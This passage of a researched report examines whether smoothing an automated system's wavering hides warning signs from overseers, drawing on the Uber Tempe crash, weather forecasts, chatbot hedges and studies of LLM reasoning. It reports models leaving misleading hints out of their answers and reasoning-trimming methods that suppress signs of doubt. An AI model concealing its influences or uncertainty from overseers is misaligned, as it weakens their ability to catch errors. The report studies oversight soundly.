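These tests presented the user's suggestion with the question, so they don't directly measure how a model responds when a user objects to its earlier answer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other kinds of pressure, including hostile frustration over several turns.

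This kind of training teaches a model to repeat its own answer to the plain question, which may be wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time on plain questions and the training works perfectly, it will also be right 80% of the time under pressure, and will repeat its wrong answers as firmly as its right ones. Irpan and colleagues warn that the same process could make a model consistently unsafe, and they removed examples in which its original behavior was unsafe. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) offers ways to make a model's answers agree with each other, but acknowledges that it has no effective method for also making them agree with reality.

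A model also has to distinguish an empty objection from a good one. Irpan and colleagues caution that training might teach models to ignore too much, and that their tests were not exhaustive. A model that never changed its answer would ignore new evidence as well as empty objections. In the earlier example of 200 reversals, it would look completely steady but be right 92 times, compared with 108 for the model that wavered.

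## When smoothing hides doubt from overseers

An overseer has to watch an automated system and step in when it fails. Smoothing that makes a ride pleasant for passengers can hide the system's wavering from the overseer, and that wavering may be the earliest sign of trouble. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian after its software relabeled her many times while the car kept a steady speed.

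### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h) just before 10 p.m. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

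| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
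| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only after tracking them continuously as a pedestrian, and it never labeled her as one.

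The car kept its speed for about four seconds because none of its predictions put her in its path. Nobody had designed a filter to hide the changing labels. The slight slowing near the end was for a right turn the car had already planned.

Deliberate smoothing began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software detected that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, so the car began what Uber called action suppression. It held off braking for one second, unless the operator took over sooner, while the software checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber had added this step because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless extreme maneuvers. The car did not alert the operator when the suppression began.

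When the one-second delay ended, the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard if doing so would only make a collision less severe. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### What else went wrong

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. She last looked down six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision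 to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

Uber had removed other protections. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in the car, who used a laptop to follow the car's path and note unexpected behavior. The remaining operator had a tablet that showed the route and the car's movement.

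A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit the woman even without the one-second hold. It was about 22 meters from her when the hold began. If it had started braking then, its limit on jerk (5 meters per second cubed), which restricted how quickly braking could increase, would have left it traveling at about 35 mph on impact. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

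Recognizing her earlier would have made far more difference. Uber reran the scene with software from September 2018, which identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided the crash. By then, the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, which is also a kind of smoothing but steadies the estimate instead of hiding it.

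An earlier alert might also have helped, but only if it came very early. The NTSB estimated that a driver had to brake hard about two seconds before impact to stop in time. About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator had taken control three seconds after the car warned her that the automation was disengaging. If she had responded at the same pace, she would have needed an alert five seconds before impact, when the label had changed only once. She would not have seen a display of the labels, because she was looking at her phone.

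### The windstorm that stayed in the headlines

Burgeno and Joslyn, who ran the snow experiments, give an example of forecasters keeping a forecast steady at the expense of accuracy. On Wednesday, October 12, 2016, forecasters first warned that the remains of a typhoon could bring historic winds to western Washington that Saturday. They say the chance of an extreme storm was clearly falling by late Friday, but forecasters did not downgrade the public forecast right away. The extreme winds never arrived, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

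Burgeno and Joslyn think the forecasters wanted to preserve trust by staying consistent. Mass (2016), a meteorologist who had forecast the storm, gives a more complicated account in *A Deeper Look at Saturday's Storm*. He writes that by Thursday nearly all the models showed a much weaker and smaller storm. That morning, the National Weather Service's Seattle office published a forecast giving a one-in-three chance of a historic windstorm and a two-in-three chance that the storm would pass farther offshore and bring inland areas only the kind of wind they get a couple of times a season.

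The doubt was therefore public, but many people didn't register it. Some media outlets still predicted a repeat of the region's most famous storm, shoppers emptied stores, and organizations canceled activities even for hours when there was no threat. Afterwards, the Associated Press (2016) wrote that the storm had been "billed as a potentially apocalyptic typhoon".

The storm's center passed about 60 miles west of where most models had put it, which Mass considers a modest error for a forecast made a day ahead. Not all the new data pointed to a weaker threat on land. One major model moved the storm's path closer to shore as the day approached, according to slides from CW3E (2016), a weather research center in San Diego. The case is good evidence that a public warning can stay the same after the odds it was based on have changed, but weaker evidence that forecasters knowingly chose consistency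 over accuracy. If they did so to protect trust, the snow experiments give that choice only limited support, since errors usually lowered trust more than changes to the forecast did.

The harm depended on what people had to decide. Suppose canceling a festival costs $10,000 and getting caught in the storm costs $20,000. The organizer should cancel only if the chance of the storm is above 50%, so a warning that still sounds nearly certain leads to the wrong choice when the chance is one in three. A household that can spend $20 on generator fuel to avoid a $500 loss should buy the fuel at any chance above 4%, so the outdated warning does it no harm.

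### Is raw wavering worth seeing?

The argument against smoothing is that overseers can learn from a system's wavering, even though no designer intended it as a signal. If a car brakes briefly at an apparently empty corner, the driver learns that the software may be having trouble there. Smoothing removes the braking but not the uncertainty, so the car behaves the same way in easy and hard cases. The driver may then stop watching closely and discover a problem only when the car can no longer handle the situation.

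Some evidence suggests that steadiness makes people relax. In the cockpit experiments, people caught fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of complacency. But she started the television show before the car reached a public road, so its steady driving that evening can't be what made her relax.

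Designers can reply that most wavering in labels is noise. Suppose a car tracks 10,000 objects and misjudges ten of them dangerously. Labels flicker for nine of those ten and for 291 harmless objects. Only 3% of the flickering labels then indicate danger, and a car that braked hard for all of them would brake needlessly 291 times. Needless braking can cause crashes. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its cars in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed a false alarm.

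Yet a weak sign can be useful if the response to it causes little disruption. In the example, a flicker raises the chance of danger from 0.1% to 3%, which is too low to justify hard braking but may well justify a glance at the road. Uber's design allowed neither response, because it suppressed the braking and gave no alert. Uber later phased out the suppression and reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

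An overseer who has to glance up 300 times to catch nine dangers may stop looking. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew people away from their other work. People who checked language models' reasoning described a similar burden in interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). They said the reasoning was too long and repetitive, and hard to follow when the model corrected itself or branched off. But one of them used the repetition as a guide to where errors might be.

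### "Wait" and "maybe" in a model's reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering allow a more direct test of whether wavering is a useful signal. Their reasoning often contains words such as "wait" and "maybe", and developers can shorten or rewrite it before anyone reads it.

Hesitant words carry some information about the model's state. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems" were common at points where the model's probabilities were spread over many possible next words. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that two small models were less accurate on competition math problems when their solutions contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm". Harder sets of problems also produced more of these words, so they may mostly indicate difficulty. An overseer could still use them, since hard problems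 deserve more checking.

Some of the hesitation is probably a habit that models pick up in training. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary models. The reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their responses, depending on the model and test, compared with 4% to 28% for the ordinary models. Yet the two groups scored about the same on confidence calibration. A reader who treated every "wait" as a warning would distrust the reasoning models far more, without good reason.

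Hesitation may also add little to what a reader can already see from the length of the reasoning. In many models, longer reasoning is more often wrong. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that discards reasoning when the model assigns low probabilities to its own words, and found that much of what the method detected was length. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) did find that the way a model's uncertainty changed as it reasoned strongly predicted whether its answer was right, but that measure comes from the model's internal probabilities, which readers don't see.

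The final answer can be a poor substitute for the reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that as they reasoned, their confidence in the final answer rose almost equally for right and wrong answers. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared two versions of one such model. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty about 90% of the time in the version without written reasoning, but only 49% of the time in the version with it, no better than guessing. The effect was weaker in two other families of models. Where this happens, reasoning smooths the final answer even if no designer tried to, and any remaining signs of doubt are in the written reasoning.

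Answers can also leave out what influenced them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave 12 models misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a hint affected the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning. A misleading hint is different from doubt, but an overseer would want to know about both.

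### Shorter and tidier reasoning

Methods that shorten reasoning also remove hesitation. The training method *ExpThink* (2026) reduced the number of words such as "wait", "but" and "not sure" by 78.8% and the number of steps by 63.1%. Each remaining step therefore contained about 43% fewer of these words on average, so the reasoning became less hesitant as well as shorter. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.3%. Much of the hesitation was evidently unnecessary for getting the answer, but nobody tested whether it would have helped a reader spot wrong answers.

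*CALM* (2026) blocked the words "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" without lowering accuracy, but methods that ended a model's reasoning early often turned right answers into wrong ones, apparently because they cut off later corrections. Short reasoning can also leave a model too confident. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on tasks with several correct solutions. As the tasks became harder, models that reasoned briefly found a smaller share of the solutions but stayed just as confident, whereas their confidence fell when they reasoned at length.

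Studies with human readers have mostly varied the layout or tone of the reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 2026) showed 50 people LLM reasoning in six formats, and inserted one error into some of it. People preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and tended to report high trust but little willingness to check. This suggests that a format shouldn't be chosen just because readers like it. The study didn't measure the effect of removing hesitation, because even the plain version was short and tidy, and the researchers inserted the errors after the reasoning was written.

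The tone experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* comes closer. The researchers gave 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral question in hedged wording (such as "perhaps"), neutral wording, or confident wording (such as "without doubt"). Compared with neutral wording, confident wording reduced the odds of a reader reporting an error by about 39%. If half the readers reported an error in the neutral version, about 38% would do so in the confident one. Readers' trust in the model and agreement with it hardly changed, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the effect.

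That figure covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The researchers also assigned the wording at random, so the hedges were unrelated to where the errors were.

The same experiment suggests that polishing can also make errors harder to notice. Readers noticed 69% of contradictions but only 39% of omissions, where the reasoning skipped a necessary step. (They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound versions.) An editor who deletes a contradiction without resolving it may leave an omission that most readers would miss.

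Some rewriting leaves out opposing considerations altogether. For an experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), the researchers had a model's long reasoning condensed into three reasons supporting its decision, with instructions to make the text sound as if the writer were still figuring things out. Such a text sounds deliberative but doesn't show readers the arguments against the decision.

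A tidier presentation can also reveal doubt. One participant in the tests of *ReTrace* said the diagrams made them notice that part of the reasoning was checking the answer, which they had missed in the raw text. It is plausible that polishing hides useful warnings from readers, but none of these experiments tested this directly by comparing how many errors people caught in the same reasoning with and without the model's own signs of doubt.

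### When hiding doubt does harm

Whether a delay hurts an overseer depends on how much time is left. The Tempe operator needed roughly five seconds to respond and stop the car. If the software had recognized the collision eight seconds ahead, a silent one-second hold would have left her seven seconds, which was enough. It recognized the collision only 1.2 seconds ahead, which was too late for her even without the hold. The more serious flaw was that the design relied on her to act during the hold but didn't alert her when it began.

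Smoothing does little harm if the hidden changes would not affect anyone's decision, as with the household buying generator fuel. It can help if it makes the estimate more accurate, as when Uber's later software kept a pedestrian's earlier positions. A designer can also smooth a car's movements and warn the overseer in some other way, which works if the warning arrives in time and the overseer notices it.

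Hiding a model's hesitation only when it is confident can still hide mistakes from overseers. *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (2025) describes a method that blocks words that start another round of checking when a language model is highly certain of its current answer. The method shortened the reasoning with little loss of accuracy. But if the model is confidently wrong, blocking these words may prevent the check that would have exposed the mistake, and the reader sees only a short, assured answer.

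Developers can record a system's wavering without displaying it, and test whether it predicts errors before they decide to hide it from overseers. Suppose a self-driving car switched its label at least three times for each of 200 objects, and misjudged the paths of 40 of them, compared with 50 of the other 9,800. The error rate is then 20% for the objects whose labels kept switching and about 0.5% for the rest, so hiding the switching would deprive overseers of a valuable warning. If the two rates were about equal, overseers would lose almost nothing by not seeing it.

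## Stating uncertainty while behaving steadily

If a system's wavering predicts errors, designers can still keep its behavior steady and report the uncertainty separately. A car could hold its speed while a dashboard display shows low confidence, a forecaster could add a percentage, and a chatbot could begin an answer with "I'm not sure, but". Such a signal helps only if it predicts errors, if people notice it in time, and if they can tell what to do about it.

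### Uncertainty displays in cars

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports a driving simulator study of 34 people. The car drove itself along a motorway at a constant 70 mph (113 km/h) through changing fog while the participants did a visual search task on a tablet. One group also had a dashboard display of an animated heartbeat, which beat 50 times a minute in clear weather and 140 in the thickest fog, when visibility was about 90 meters. In that fog, the car asked the driver to take over, with a stopped vehicle seven seconds ahead.

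| During the takeover | No display | Heartbeat display | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s | Yes |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² | Yes |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s | No |

Drivers with the display took over more safely without reacting significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from what they already knew about the traffic. When the fog thickened, drivers with the display spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road and about that much less on the tablet. Drivers without the display did not change where they looked. When the researchers froze the simulation earlier in the drive and asked about the surroundings, the display group answered more questions correctly.

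Trust ratings fell in fog only among drivers who had the display. Everyone could see the fog, so the display must have added something, perhaps the idea that fog impairs the car's sensors as well as human vision. A sentence of explanation before the drive might have had some of the same effect, but no group received only an explanation.

The signal was also bound to look useful, because the car failed only once, when the heartbeat was at its fastest. The experiment therefore can't show how drivers would cope with a failure while the heartbeat was slow. The car with the dirty sensor, described earlier, would badly underestimate the risk and so display a slow heartbeat, and a driver who had learned to rely on the display might be looking at the tablet.

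There is also a limit to how steady the car should be. In fog that cuts visibility to 90 meters, a driver going 70 mph sees less than three seconds of road ahead. It is better to slow down in such fog, whatever the dashboard shows.

Two earlier studies, which Kunze and colleagues summarize, also found benefits. Beller and colleagues (2013) displayed a drawing of an uncertain face when the situation was unclear, and drivers then had more time before a potential collision. Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed the car's uncertainty on a seven-bar scale. Drivers who saw the scale looked away from the road for longer than those who didn't, yet took over from the car faster. A display can therefore free people's attention by showing them when they don't need to watch.

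The heartbeat display took drivers' attention away from their search tasks. Drivers who had it completed fewer tasks than the others, even in clear weather, and reported significantly more effort. They spent about 12% of their time looking at the display before the takeover, and particularly disliked having to keep checking it. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever uncertainty rose, which is easy to miss while looking at a tablet.

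In *Enhancing driving safety and user experience through unobtrusive and function-specific feedback* (2017), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues criticized displays that drivers must regularly glance at. One alternative is to put the signal where people are already looking. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) evaluates three ways to show a car's uncertainty while the driver does another task on a head-up display. These designs are meant to draw the driver's gaze back to the road.

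The heartbeat also showed drivers how worried to be, but not what about. It gave them a reason to look up, and the takeover request was then their signal to act. If the car had shown only the heartbeat, they would have had to work out for themselves when to take control.

### Snow forecasts with a percentage

Forecasters can state their uncertainty precisely by giving probabilities. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) reviews an experiment in which people used temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. Those who also saw the chance of freezing trusted the forecasts more, and forecast errors did less harm to their trust and decisions. Another experiment found that adding probabilities preserved trust better than reducing false alarms.

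It was less clear whether a percentage would also protect trust when a forecast changes. Burgeno and Joslyn included probabilities in the first of their 2020 snow experiments and found that including them made no difference. But six inches of snow fell half the time whatever percentage the forecast gave, so students had good reason to ignore it.

Burgeno and Joslyn tried again with reliable probabilities in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (2023). Each of 398 students made 130 decisions about closing schools, using forecasts based on those for a real storm in the eastern United States. Half of the students also saw the chance of six or more inches of snow, which the researchers had adjusted to roughly match how often that much fell.

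Students who saw the percentage rated their trust at 3.99 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.82 for those who didn't. Errors also reduced trust less among students who saw it. Each additional inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 13% in that group and by 17% in the other.

This time, larger revisions slightly increased trust, more so when students saw the percentage. Because trust didn't fall, the experiment couldn't show whether a percentage softens the loss of trust after a revision. One possible reason for the increase is that most revisions were upward, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than the revised forecast predicted, so the change had been in the right direction. Revisions also crossed the six-inch line less often than in the earlier experiments, so fewer of them reversed the advice about closing.

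Reliable probabilities may explain why the percentage mattered in 2023 but not in 2020. Another possible explanation is that the later experiment used realistic forecasts with much larger errors and revisions. A direct test of the first explanation would give two groups the same forecasts and outcomes, with reliable percentages for one group and unreliable ones for the other.

The percentage also helped students make decisions. As before, students lost two points for closing and six for wrongly staying open, so closing was the better choice whenever the chance of six inches or more was above 33%. Among students who saw the percentage, the odds of closing were 44 times as high when closing was the better choice as when it wasn't, compared with 23 times as high among the others. But students with the percentage lost only about 0.04 fewer points per decision on average, or five points over the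 whole experiment, which was worth about 16 cents.

This signal was easy to act on because it gave the chance of the one event that mattered to the decision, so a student could compare 30% with the 33% break-even point. A student given a forecast labeled "low confidence" would have known that the snowfall might differ from four inches, but not whether six inches was likely.

### Chatbots that say they aren't sure

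Chatbots usually express doubt in words. Members of the research group that later ran the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta tested such hedges in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, and everyone could search the web. Three groups also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong, and a fourth group had no AI.

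For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Right answers |
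|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's confidence in the AI and their agreement with it, and significantly raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The group without AI performed best, and spent less time on each question than people whose AI never hedged (1.57 minutes versus 2.13).

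It may seem odd that random hedges improved accuracy. They helped because people were relying too much on an AI that was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made them more cautious was useful. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group shows the cost as well as the benefit:

| Share of people's answers that were right | Unhedged AI answer | Hedged AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-person, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
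| First-person, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge helped by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and hurt by 3.0 points when it was right. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, first-person hedges placed at random would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the break-even point would be about 57%.

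Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. If it added first-person hedges to a random half of them, people would lose about 14 right answers and gain about four. If it instead hedged 80 of its 100 wrong answers and only 120 of its right ones, people would gain about seven and lose about four. Hedges from an accurate chatbot are therefore useful only if they track its errors. Research that Kim and colleagues review found that the hedges of earlier language models tracked errors poorly. The stated confidence of Tran's small model also tracked errors poorly.

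The wording of a hedge may affect how cautious people are about answers without one. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw hedges. First-person hedges may therefore have made people warier of the AI in general. Consistent with this, people in the first-person group were less willing to use the AI again (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 without hedges), although they rated its trustworthiness about the same. The analysis of right and wrong answers was exploratory, so the differences in accuracy need confirmation.

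People overrelied on wrong answers even when the AI hedged. They got at most 52% of these questions right, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. A hedge doesn't show which part of the answer is doubtful or where to check it. Eleven people said the hedges led them to open the AI's links, and 13 said they did their own search. Just over half of those who saw hedges thought the AI couldn't answer the question properly, but a few thought it was avoiding blame or trying to seem human. Someone who takes a hedge as a legal disclaimer has little reason to check that answer.

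### Robots that warn or ask for help

Van den Brule and colleagues (2016) tested gestures that a robot used to warn people when it was likely to perform badly. People considered the robot more trustworthy and reliable when its gestures predicted poor performance than when they didn't. They had to learn what the gestures meant, but those who did took preventive action right after one. The gestures in Moon's experiments instead helped people and robots settle who would move first.

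People don't have to learn how to interpret a request for help, because it specifies exactly what they should do. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves while a person supervised it through video feeds. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when nothing was in the way and 75% when there were obstacles. It could try to collect an object or ask the supervisor to do it by remote control, and the supervisor could interrupt any attempt that looked likely to fail.

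The team earned three points if the robot succeeded, lost four if it failed, earned one if it asked for help, and earned none if the supervisor interrupted. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object was therefore worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4, or 1.25 points on average. Asking was worth one point, so trying was better only if the supervisor would let the robot proceed more than 80% of the time.

Using data from 33 people in a first experiment, the researchers estimated that supervisors let the robot try a hard object 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. They then programmed the robot to ask for help with a hard object unless it estimated at least a 73% chance that the supervisor's trust was high. At that threshold, the supervisor would let the robot proceed almost exactly 80% of the time.

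In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. Their median score was 84 with the robot that asked and 69 with the other. On a questionnaire after each session, their trust averaged 50.7 for the robot that asked and 44.9 for the other.

Luck may explain part of the difference in scores. If the robot succeeded as often as in the first experiment, it would average only about 81 points even if nobody ever interrupted it. The experiment also didn't include a robot that randomly asked for help with hard objects, so it doesn't show that estimating the supervisor's trust was necessary.

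It is also unclear whether asking for help raises trust by itself. The researchers estimated that asking for help with a hard object restored a supervisor's low trust 13% of the time, but the standard error was 17 percentage points, so the true figure could be zero. Succeeding at a hard object seemed to restore trust much more often, 64% of the time, though that estimate was uncertain too.

The robot's rule also has a drawback for supervisors. Every hard object carried the same 25% risk of failure, but the robot asked for help when the supervisor was likely to interrupt. With a trusting supervisor, it attempted hard objects without asking. That supervisor would be wrong to take the lack of a request as a sign of safety, and would also be the least likely to step in.

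That policy made sense only because the robot lost just four points for each failure. If it had lost ten, an attempt at a hard object would have lost 0.25 points on average, and the robot should always have asked. But when the robot asks, the supervisor has to do the work, so a robot that asks too often leaves the supervisor with most of the job.

### Separate signals compared with raw hesitation

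None of these experiments directly compared a separate uncertainty signal with hesitation in the system's behavior. The car drove steadily even for drivers without the heartbeat display, and the robot that never asked for help didn't hesitate either.

The 2023 snow experiment comes closest to testing this, because every student saw the forecasts change and half also saw a percentage chance. Each additional inch of revision raised the odds that students would close the school by about 44%, whereas seeing the percentage led them to close mainly when closing was the better choice.

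Revisions also improved decisions slightly, but partly because, in this particular storm, larger revisions tended to come with a higher chance of six inches of snow, so the extra caution was often justified. No group saw a steady forecast with a percentage, so the experiment shows the benefit of adding a percentage to a forecast that visibly changes, but it didn't test using a percentage in place of those changes.

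To compare hesitation with stated uncertainty in a car, researchers could use the same risk estimates for both groups. Whenever the estimate rose, one group's car would brake briefly, and the other's would keep its speed and sound a quiet tone. The researchers would have to allow for the extra response time that even brief braking gives a driver. A driver who is reading would feel the car brake but might not look at a display, so braking could work better than a purely visual signal. A tone would remove much of that advantage and would not surprise the driver behind.
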